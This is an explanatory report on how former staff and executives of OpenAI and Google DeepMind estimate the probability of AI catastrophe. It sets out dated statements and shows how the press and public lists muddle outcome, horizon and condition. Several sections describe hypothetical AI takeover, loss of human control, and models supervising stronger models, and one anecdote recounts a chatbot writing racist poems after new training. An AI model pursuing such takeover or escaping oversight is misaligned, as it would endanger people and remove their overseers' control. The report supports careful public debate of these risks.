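# Catastrophe probabilities from former staff and serving executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

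## Who is compared and what a catastrophe figure must specify

Current and former staff of the same company can give the public very different estimates of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to end in catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, puts the chance at about 70 percent, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a summary of an interview in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a reporter in Washington on 30 July 2026 that the odds are "very low", according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

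Subtracting one from the other cannot measure the gap between those who left and those in charge, because only one of the two is a number. When TMZ's reporter pressed Altman for a percentage, he would not give even a range. He said that anyone who can put an exact figure on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future. In September he told *Fortune* that he did not know how anyone could estimate such a thing, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026).

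The two men were also talking about different events. Altman's reported answer was about whether AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo's 70 percent, as Sözcü words it, is the chance that the present course ends in catastrophes such as human extinction, which could include catastrophes that many people survive. *He Risked Everything To Warn You*, a seemorerocks post that reproduces a description of a July 2026 interview with him, ties the 70 percent to "human extinction" in one line and to "catastrophe" a few lines later. Kokotajlo's figure also assumes that the present course continues. His group has published a plan for leaving that course, and the 70 percent does not describe a world in which governments follow it. Altman's reported answer includes no such assumption, and neither man's estimate includes a year by which the event must happen.

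### The four parts of a p(doom) figure

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined it in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It stayed insiders' shorthand until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous scientists began to warn about AI. The idea reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

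Axios calls "doom" a catch-all that covers both criminals using AI to design a biological weapon and AI systems escaping human control. The same article notes that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Some critics treat the number mainly as a way of showing that one belongs among the people who have thought hard about the risk. That criticism is fair when a speaker gives only a percentage, but it seems too dismissive of speakers who explain what their figure refers to.

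A usable catastrophe figure must specify an outcome, a horizon, a condition, and the date of the statement. The outcome is the event the probability refers to, such as extinction, the death of most people, an irreversibly damaged future, or AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back, whether or not people die. The horizon is the period within which the outcome must happen. The condition is what the speaker assumes first. Common conditions are that companies develop AI as fast as they can, or that somebody builds superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The date matters because "within ten years" runs to 2033 if said in 2023 and to 2036 if said in 2026, and because AI systems changed so much over those three years that a careful person might well have raised or lowered their estimate.

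The choice of outcome alone can change an estimate considerably. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in its *List of p(doom) values*. In that study, the same domain experts gave 3 percent for existential risk from AI and 12 percent for an AI catastrophe.

Suppose a researcher thinks it 80 percent likely that companies will build superintelligence before 2100. If they do, she thinks they are equally likely to develop it in a race or with care. She puts the probability of an AI takeover before 2100 at 45 percent after a race, 5 percent after careful development, and zero without superintelligence. She thinks a takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction, and she sees no other way for AI to cause it. Three interviewers ask her about the risk.

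| Question | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill everyone this century? | Extinction | 2100 | None | 5% |
| Will AI take control this century? | AI takeover | 2100 | None | 20% |
| Will AI take control this century if companies race to superintelligence and build it? | AI takeover | 2100 | Superintelligence, built in a race | 45% |

Race and care are equally likely, so the chance of a takeover once companies have built superintelligence is the average of 45 and 5 percent, which is 25 percent. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that they build it gives 20 percent, and a quarter of that is 5 percent. A newspaper that compared the lowest answer with the highest would report a ninefold disagreement, even though both came from one person with one set of beliefs. The time horizon also changes the answer. If she expected half of the takeovers to come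 after 2060, her answer for takeover by 2060 would be 10 percent instead of 20.

Speakers may give separate probabilities for different questions, and the press sometimes combines them. In a lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. Both remarks appear in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026). However, the article's opening sentence describes a coin toss on a takeover "over the next year or so", a forecast Christiano does not make in the quoted remarks. It combines the probability from the first remark with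 the time horizon from the second, and omits the condition about how developers build AI.

### Leavers, serving executives and serving safety staff

The comparison covers three groups of people who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Leavers had already left the company when they made their statements. Serving executives were in its top management at the time, and serving safety staff were employed there as alignment or safety researchers.

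Comparing only former staff with executives would mix two differences. Former staff no longer depend on the company, and many of those who offer figures were researchers rather than managers. If they give higher numbers, either difference might be the reason. Serving safety staff do the same kind of work as many of the former staff and have the same employer as the executives, so their figures might help separate the two explanations.

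This report classifies each statement by the job the speaker held on the day they made it. Without this rule, a few well-known people would be in the other group.

Jan Leike gave his often-repeated range in 2023, while he led OpenAI's alignment team. It is one of the few figures from a safety researcher who was still on staff at the time. He has since moved to Anthropic, and PauseAI labels him a former alignment lead at OpenAI. A reader relying on that label would group his range with those given by former staff.

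Christiano had already left OpenAI when he published a set of probabilities in April 2023, so those figures count as a former employee's. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, Axios reports, so his statements since then count as a director's. Directors are counted separately from executives because they oversee a company without running it from day to day. Sorting Christiano by his latest job would attribute views from outside the company to OpenAI's leadership in 2023.

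Dario Amodei left OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The rule counts him as former staff, but he has the commercial interests of a chief executive in the same business. Listing his figure among those of resigned researchers would mislead readers about where it comes from, so he needs a separate label wherever he appears.

Even with careful dating, the rule sorts only statements, and people may hold a view for years before they voice it. Someone who names a high figure a month after resigning may have believed it throughout the job. It is at least plausible that such silence was common inside the companies. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that many people in AI expressed concerns about AI's risks privately.

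### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Hendrycks was speaking about the only statement that serving executives, serving safety staff and staff who later left all signed. His organization, the Center for AI Safety, released the 22-word sentence on 30 May 2023. *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other risks to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, by Roose's count. The organization confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

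The signers from OpenAI's management were Altman, the chief technology officer Mira Murati and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba also signed, as did Mark Chen, then head of frontiers research, and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the board. Leike signed as head of the alignment team and Kokotajlo as a member of the policy staff. The signers from Google DeepMind included the chief executive Demis Hassabis, the chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and the chief AGI scientist Shane Legg (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, who each led an alignment team there, also signed, as did the researcher Neel Nanda. The Center for AI Safety's page lists the jobs these people held in 2023, so it is useful for applying the sorting rule. For instance, it lists Christiano as director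 of the Alignment Research Center and Amodei as chief executive of Anthropic.

Altman and Kokotajlo signed the same sentence while working for the same company. Three years later, Altman says "very low" and Kokotajlo says about 70 percent, and neither has withdrawn his signature. The sentence names an outcome, extinction, but gives no time horizon, condition or probability. It commits signers to treating the risk of extinction as a priority. Someone who puts extinction at 70 percent can sign it sincerely, and so can someone who puts it at 1 percent, because a small chance of losing everyone may justify a great deal of effort.

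Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or the remedies. The press release's headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which reads like a claim about the size of the danger, but the statement's signers had agreed only on how much attention the risk deserves.

At most, then, a signature from Altman or Hassabis is evidence that in May 2023 he did not think the chance of extinction was zero. That is a bound, a statement that gives only a floor or a ceiling. It also assumes he was sincere. Some critics at the time suspected a publicity exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favor, and if they were right, the signatures are even weaker evidence.

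### Public lists of p(doom) values

Most people who want to compare figures will start from an existing list. The longest well-known list is a table in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia, with 39 entries as of November 2026. PauseAI's page ranks estimates from individuals and surveys alongside familiar risks, such as Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Simon Fraser University's website has a chart, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, that accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. The chart groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work and marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems.

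These lists are useful for finding statements, but their figures are poorly suited to calculation, as some of their compilers admit. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, and Simon Fraser University asks readers to treat direct comparisons with caution. The encyclopedia table puts estimates of different things in one column under one heading. According to its footnotes, one entry covers human extinction by 2100, another covers extinction within a decade of 2026, and a third assumes that someone creates superintelligence. The entry for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson includes every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

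Missing and misleading dates are a less obvious problem. PauseAI gives no dates for the individual statements. The encyclopedia table has a date column, but nine entries leave it blank. One of them is for Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, so readers can't tell from the table whether he spoke as an executive or as an outsider. Other dates don't show when the person spoke. Legg's entry is dated May 2025, when an editor looked up the web page, but the interview took place in May 2011, before Google owned DeepMind. A reader who relied on the listed date would mistake a fourteen-year-old answer for a recent view from inside Google.

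A subtler defect is how these sources treat executives who decline to give a number. The encyclopedia table records Altman's remark that the risk is "big enough to take seriously" as ">0%", and does the same with Hassabis's remark that it is worth researching very carefully. Literally, the symbol covers everything from one in a billion to near certainty, but readers may take it to mean a tiny number, which neither man stated. The May 2026 version of PauseAI's list includes Kokotajlo, Leike and Christiano but not Altman or Hassabis. Because the list ranks numbers, it cannot include people who don't give one, and an average over its names would leave out the executives whose views are in question.

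## What former OpenAI staff and OpenAI's leaders have said

Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, have each estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe more than once. Several others warned of disaster when they left but gave no probability in the statements the press reported. Sam Altman, who still runs the company, has discussed the risk but declined to give a figure when asked. Reporters and summarizers have sometimes kept a speaker's percentage but changed the event it described, so the wording of each statement matters as much as the number.

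### Daniel Kokotajlo's 70 percent

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and quit in April 2024. About two months later, a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald also ran covered nine current and former employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness. The reporter wrote that Kokotajlo put the probability that advanced AI will "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity" at 70 percent.

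That phrase is the reporter's, and it covers a wide range of outcomes. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would presumably count as catastrophic harm, although most people would survive it. The article gives no date by which the disaster must happen and no assumption about how companies or governments behave. It also mentions that Kokotajlo saw a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027, but that is a separate forecast, and nowhere in the article does he predict a 70 percent chance of doom by that year.

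He was clearly worried before he left. He says he told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree. In his farewell email he told his team, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." Neither remark includes a probability, and the article does not show when he arrived at 70 percent, so the figure counts as a former employee's estimate.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo gave the same number, 70 percent, on Steven Bartlett's interview program *The Diary of a CEO*, this time as the chance that the present course of AI development ends badly. Accounts of the interview differ on what "badly" means. *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, by the blogger gcoleman86, has "human extinction" in the headline, but its opening paragraph refers to everyone dying or something nearly as bad. Its next paragraph gives a seven in ten chance of "catastrophe" and attributes that estimate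 to Kokotajlo and his colleagues together. In a summary on the website Summify, the 70 percent covers disastrous outcomes that might include extinction.

It seems safer to read the 70 percent as his probability of the broader outcome, which matches the 2024 wording and Summify's summary. The text below gcoleman86's headline also uses broader terms than extinction. If so, his probability of extinction alone is at most 70 percent and could be much lower.

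Kokotajlo's view may also have changed even though the number did not. The 2024 article gives the figure without conditions, while the 2026 figure assumes that the present course continues. If he had already allowed in 2024 for the possibility that governments would step in, the two figures are estimates of different things, and his overall estimate in 2026 would be somewhat below 70 percent. It might not be far below, because his group's plan for a safer course needs the United States and China to agree by 2029 to open their most advanced AI projects to each other's inspection, and to put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to gcoleman86, Kokotajlo regards the plan as a wish list rather than a forecast.

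### Paul Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. By April 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded to work on alignment theory. That month he gave two probabilities on the *Bankless* podcast, both reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023). He thought there was "maybe" a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also spoke of "up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

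Bove's headline used the first of these numbers, but someone compiling a list could have chosen either. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, published the month before, lists Christiano at 10 to 20 percent and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35 percent, among others. The podcast's other number would have placed Christiano above Lifland.

Some listeners misread the podcast figures, so Christiano published a longer set that separated the outcomes. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces this set, which has three main figures.

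The first is a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. This includes 15 percentage points for takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 for a later takeover, in which the systems humans build stay under control but build smarter systems that take over.

The second is a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI, which he defined as AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 points. The other 9 are for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, during the upheaval that powerful AI brings. By "most" he meant more than half, so the estimate includes outcomes short of extinction.

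The third is a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. He added the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". After those other mistakes, most people may still be alive and humans may still be in charge.

The podcast answer of a "50-50 chance of doom" is close to the 46 percent for a ruined future. The other podcast answer, "10 to 20%", is close to the 11 percent for a takeover in which most people die, though that answer also covered takeovers that kill "many" people but not most.

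Christiano's ten-year period is unusual because it starts when somebody builds powerful AI rather than on a calendar date. Readers would need to know when he expected powerful AI to arrive to turn the 20 percent into a probability for, say, 2040. The 7 points for later takeovers have no deadline, although he wrote in the discussion below his post that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years.

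Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely. He said they had about half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33, 50 or 66 percent on different days without having learned anything new. The difference between his estimates of 20 and 22 percent is therefore meaningless, and even a move from 46 to 60 percent in a later interview would be weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

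His main figures also take into account the efforts people will make to prevent a disaster. When asked what would happen without such efforts, he raised his estimate for takeover by human-built systems from 15 percent to about 50 percent. He thought an eventual takeover was 80 to 90 percent likely if nobody ever made any effort. He was uneasy about these conditional figures because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products behave, so it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean.

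### Christiano as a director in 2026

Christiano returned to OpenAI in an oversight role on 9 September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices throughout OpenAI. He also attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. In its announcement, the foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said that people who challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. It would therefore be unfair to both Christiano and OpenAI to treat his estimates as the company's.

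His statement on joining contained no percentage. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", in which case "most people could die", as Axios reported. "I expect" must mean a probability above 50 percent, but only for loss of control, and only if superintelligence arrives before alignment improves. He also saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That second remark has a rough time frame and no condition, but "meaningful" could describe a risk of 2 percent or of 30 percent.

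Two months later, from 9 to 11 November, he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In the first of the three lectures, he said he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the transcript published in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He defined takeover as AI systems pursuing goals of their own and controlling what happens on Earth as humans do now. Under his definition, anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

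He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but the definition does not require any deaths. He gave no number for the three years either. He said there is no model or record of similar events from which to derive one, and that a person might reasonably call the risk 10, 50 or 90 percent.

Christiano then gave the coin-flip estimate, which assumes that people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hoped the true probability was much lower, because he did not think developers would take the very fastest route. He said the risk would still be "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, again without giving a number. The podcast host, Rob Wiblin, describes the risk in his introduction to the transcript as perhaps as high as 50 percent without significant additional precautions. Wiblin's condition is looser than Christiano's, since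 developers could fail to add precautions without going as fast as possible.

His coin-flip estimate in 2026 resembles one he gave in 2023, when he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it. That condition is close to the one he described in 2026, "as quickly as we can in the easiest way", so his conditional estimate seems to have hardly moved in three and a half years. His timing has changed far more. In 2023 he counted from whenever powerful AI arrived, but in 2026 he was talking about the next three years and saw meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. The following evening he widened that window to between six and eighteen months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

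The most alarming number from the lectures is the "maybe 20 percent" chance of grave personal harm within a year. In the quotation Wilkins printed, this harm includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. It might include someone whose city loses power for months because of a rogue AI system, so the category is broader than takeover and much broader than extinction.

The year in the quotation could run from the lecture to November 2027, or it could begin with some later event, such as the arrival of superintelligence. Christiano's other remarks that month favor the first reading. According to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast episode published on 16 November, Christiano thought there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.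 If all of the harm came through superintelligence, a 20 percent risk within a year of the lecture would imply a 60 percent chance that superintelligence goes badly wrong in that time if it arrives, since a third of 60 is 20. That is not far from his coin flip. A 20 percent risk counted from the arrival of superintelligence would seem oddly low for someone who expects to lose control of it.

In the same interview, however, Christiano described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, interprets this as a statement about loss of control. Christiano added that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down much.

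"More like 10 than 1" is a remark about orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it rules out only the lowest figures, those below about 3 percent if one compares ratios or below 5.5 percent if one compares differences. So it does not contradict the 20 percent, particularly as the 20 percent also covers collateral damage. But neither remark gives Christiano's single best estimate for the coming year, and it would be wrong to average them because they do not measure the same thing.

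### Warnings without a number

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention to extinction risk than any of these figures did, but his statement included no estimate of his own. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, and had spent three years across the two companies on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", in a post quoted at length in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

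Coxon's central claim was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This specifies extinction within a little over four years but gives no probability, because "could" is true of anything possible. Coxon was also describing what other people believe, so his sentence does not show how likely he himself thinks extinction is.

His description of what AI's builders believe may not fit OpenAI's staff as well as Anthropic's. Later in the post he contrasted his two employers, saying that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, whereas at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

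The number that many readers associate with Coxon came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is not counted as former OpenAI staff in this comparison. He replied to the post with a probability of more than 10 percent within the next decade. Coxon's time horizon ends around 2030 and Hubinger's around 2036.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, belonged to the same group as Kokotajlo in a *New York Times* article that June. He objected to what he saw as an attitude at OpenAI of releasing things and fixing them afterward. His complaint didn't include a probability of catastrophe, so presenting Kokotajlo's 70 percent as the whole group's view attributes it to Saunders without evidence.

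Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and announced his departure in January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". When he thought about raising a family or saving for retirement, he wrote, he wondered, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" The question suggests that he did not think the risk was negligible, but we can't infer a probability from it, since a person might worry this much about a 5 percent chance of extinction or a 50 percent one.

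David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's product releases, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and said that the company's "culture is broken". An article about him, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026), also mentions a "50% chance we all die" in its headline. A different expert gave that estimate, but someone skimming the headline could easily attribute it to Robinson.

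Dario Amodei, the former OpenAI employee who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure well below Kokotajlo's. The phrase could cover anything from extinction to a long dictatorship, and Amodei set no deadline.

### Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki

On 30 July 2026, Altman was asked about AI wiping out humanity and called the chance "very low". The question did not specify a time frame or any conditions. In the headline of *Sam Altman on A.I.'s Future*, TMZ wrote that robots "probably" won't wipe us out, which is a much weaker claim. Someone who thought extinction was 40 percent likely could still say that it probably won't happen.

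Six weeks later, *Fortune* asked him a more specific question, about a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. The interview took place on Friday 11 September, in the week of Coxon's resignation, and the magazine published it the next day. The question seems to combine Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline. Neither man had said there was a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030.

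According to Prothom Alo, Altman declined to estimate the risk but said that "whether it's 10 or eight or six", the companies have a tremendous responsibility and must not let egos or profit get in the way. He said they need to act so that "we are not taking any of those numbers of risk", and that he believed they could.

Altman used "10 or eight or six" to illustrate his point that the exact figure should make no difference to how companies behave. He had just said that he did not know how to estimate the risk, and the first number came from the question he was asked. His words therefore do not support listing his p(doom) as "6–10%". By saying that companies can avoid such risks, he also made clear that he does not regard any of those figures as fixed.

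The two interviews also don't show that Altman became more worried over the summer, though he may have. In July he was asked about the size of the risk, while in September he spent most of his answer on how much risk is acceptable. A person can consistently believe that extinction is very unlikely and that a 6 percent chance of it would be intolerable. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him as saying that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he would be willing to let down OpenAI's investors if he had to pause or stop development. These are commitments about what he would do, and they give little evidence of how likely he thinks a pause or stop will be necessary.

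Altman also fears outcomes other than extinction. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that, in a post on X a few days later, he named two ways AI progress could go "very badly". In one, humans lose control of AI. In the other, a single person, company or country uses it to gain enormous power and impose its views on everyone else. Humans keep control of AI in the second case, so the July question about wiping out humanity did not cover it. His answer of "very low" therefore does not give his probability of AI catastrophe in general, which might be higher. He gave no probability for either danger.

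Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expressed concern that month. He called for "extreme caution" and said that more intervention might be needed so that "humans remain in control of the future", IBTimes Australia reported. His words are evidence that concern about losing control reaches OpenAI's senior management, but they are compatible with almost any private estimate of the probability of catastrophe that isn't tiny.

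### The statements in order of date

The table gives the wording of each statement as closely as the reports allow. "None" in the horizon or condition column means the reported statement does not include one.

| Date | Speaker and job that day | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Probability or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (podcast) | Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center; leaver | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists | "Up to a 50-50 chance" |
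| April 2023 (podcast) | Christiano, same job | Takeover with many or most humans dead | None | None | 10–20% |
| April 2023 (post) | Christiano, same job | AI takeover | None; almost all within 10 years of powerful AI | None; allows for efforts at prevention | 22% |
| April 2023 (post) | Christiano, same job | Most humans die | 10 years after powerful AI | None; allows for efforts at prevention | 20% |
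| April 2023 (post) | Christiano, same job | Irreversibly messed up future | 10 years after powerful AI | None; allows for efforts at prevention | 46% |
| April 2023 (discussion of post) | Christiano, same job | Takeover by AI that humans build | None | No effort to avoid takeover | About 50% |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo, former governance researcher; leaver | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None | None | 70% |
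| June 2024 | Saunders, former research engineer; leaver | None | None | None | No number in the reported statement |
| January 2025 | Adler, former safety researcher; leaver | Humanity may not survive | None | AGI race | "Very risky gamble" |
| 2025 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; former OpenAI staff, listed separately | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| July 2026 | Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project; leaver | Catastrophe, possibly extinction; accounts differ | None | Present course continues | 70% |
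| 30 July 2026 | Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | AI wipes out humanity | None | None | "Very low" |
| September 2026 | Coxon, resigning from Anthropic; OpenAI leaver | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None | "Could"; describes others' beliefs |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director | Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | "I expect" |
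| 11 September 2026 | Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Extinction | End of the decade, from the question | None | Did not know how to estimate it |
| September 2026 | Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI | Humans lose control of the future | None | None | "Extreme caution"; no number in the reported remarks |
| October 2026 | Robinson, former head of safety reports; leaver | None | None | None | No number in the reported statement |
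| 9 November 2026 | Christiano, OpenAI Foundation director | AI takeover | Three years | None | "High risk" |
| 9 November 2026 | Christiano, same role | AI takeover | None | Fastest and easiest development | "Something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 (lectures) | Christiano, same role | Listeners dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage | "Within a year"; starting point unclear | None | "Maybe 20 percent" |
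| 16 November 2026 (podcast) | Christiano, same role | Loss of control | Next year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November 2026 (podcast) | Christiano, same role | Loss of control | Next year | Full speed, without precautions that slow development much | "Significantly more than a 10% risk" |

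## What former Google DeepMind staff and Google's AI leaders have said

The former Google DeepMind researchers who have given a probability put it below Kokotajlo's 70 percent. Alex Turner puts the risk at one in three, and Geoffrey Irving puts it at about half if somebody builds superintelligence. Two other safety researchers who left in 2026, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, gave grave warnings but no number. Among the leaders, Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim have said little more than that the risk is greater than zero. People who compile such estimates have attributed 5 to 50 percent to Shane Legg and 10 percent to Sundar Pichai, but Legg was answering a narrow question in 2011, and Pichai's figure came from his interviewer.

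### Alex Turner's one in three

Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for two and a half years and left in June 2026, after Google signed a contract with the US Department of Defense. He objected that the deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he had rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative. Unlike Coxon, he did not resign over extinction risk, though he has often spoken about it since.

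On 23 October 2026 he told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years without being told to, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*. Few other former staff have given a probability for a specific outcome by a specific date.

Accounts of the talk differ on which outcome Turner's estimate covers. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) gives it as human extinction or a "catastrophic derailment of civilisation", which many people might survive. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), which relied on NDTV's recording, gives only human extinction, within ten years. The recording is better evidence of his words than a paraphrase, so the narrower version seems the right one to use.

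In an essay for *The Guardian* on 14 September, Turner had also given a figure of roughly one in three, but for an AI takeover and, EconoTimes notes, without a time horizon. AI systems could take over and leave people alive, so one would expect a higher figure for takeover at any time than for extinction within ten years. Turner might think a takeover would come soon and would almost certainly kill everyone. More likely, "one in three" is his general sense of the danger, and he does not adjust it for each outcome. NDTV Profit reports that he described the figure as an intuitive judgment based on his experience in safety research, not the result of a formal model.

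The accounts also leave some doubt about which causes of death he had in mind. NDTV describes the one in three as the chance that AI kills humanity without being instructed to, which would exclude a terrorist using an AI system to design a virus. EconoTimes reports him saying only that the threat does not require anyone to instruct the AI, so the figure might also include deliberate misuse.

Turner added, "It depends on what we do next." He also said he had come to describe what would happen "if we keep creating AI the way we are doing". Together, these remarks suggest that the one in three assumes no change of course, like Kokotajlo's 70 percent in 2026. But he might have meant that the figure already allows for some chance of a change, and that people can still raise or lower it. Neither report makes clear which he meant. If the figure does assume no change, his overall estimate could be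 lower than one in three, provided he thinks governments may well license the largest training runs and slow them down, as he wants.

His figure has varied. In the summer of 2026, soon after he resigned, he appeared on the podcast *Doom Debates*, whose host, Shapira, titled the episode *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. A move from 25 to 33 percent within a few months is small for an intuitive estimate, and the two figures may not refer to the same event.

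The larger change in Turner's estimate came earlier, and he was far more pessimistic before he joined Google DeepMind than after he left. He told Shapira that in late 2021, when he was a doctoral student, his estimate was 80 to 85 percent if somebody developed AGI, which he then expected to take a couple of decades. In 2022 another researcher at his university, Quintin Pope, persuaded him that some standard arguments that alignment is difficult were confused, and he began to reconsider. He now says that technical alignment work has gone "pretty awesome", although he would not call what the companies are doing safe development.

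### Geoffrey Irving's 50 percent

Irving worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was then chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he co-founded to study how to align superintelligence. Because he has left both companies, anyone who averages the two groups together should count him only once.

The online encyclopedia's table of p(doom) values lists him at 50 percent, citing a post on X from mid-October 2026. According to a footnote, the figure reflects his personal uncertainty and assumes that somebody creates superintelligence. The entry gives no time horizon and doesn't define the outcome more precisely than the table's general subject, existential catastrophe.

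In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he talked mostly about his worry that AI systems could gather power and take over, so that is plausibly the outcome he had in mind. He believes the leading companies all intend to train models to have good character, use models to help supervise other models as they grow stronger, and watch closely for bad behavior. He said this combination could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, and he called the prospect "very dicey".

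Irving is most concerned about the point at which models become more capable than people. Humans can check and correct a model's work until then, but afterwards models have to supply much of the supervision themselves, and all the evidence that they behave well comes from weaker systems. He gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on in about 2022. The team had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still gave inoffensive factual answers but readily produced horribly racist poems.

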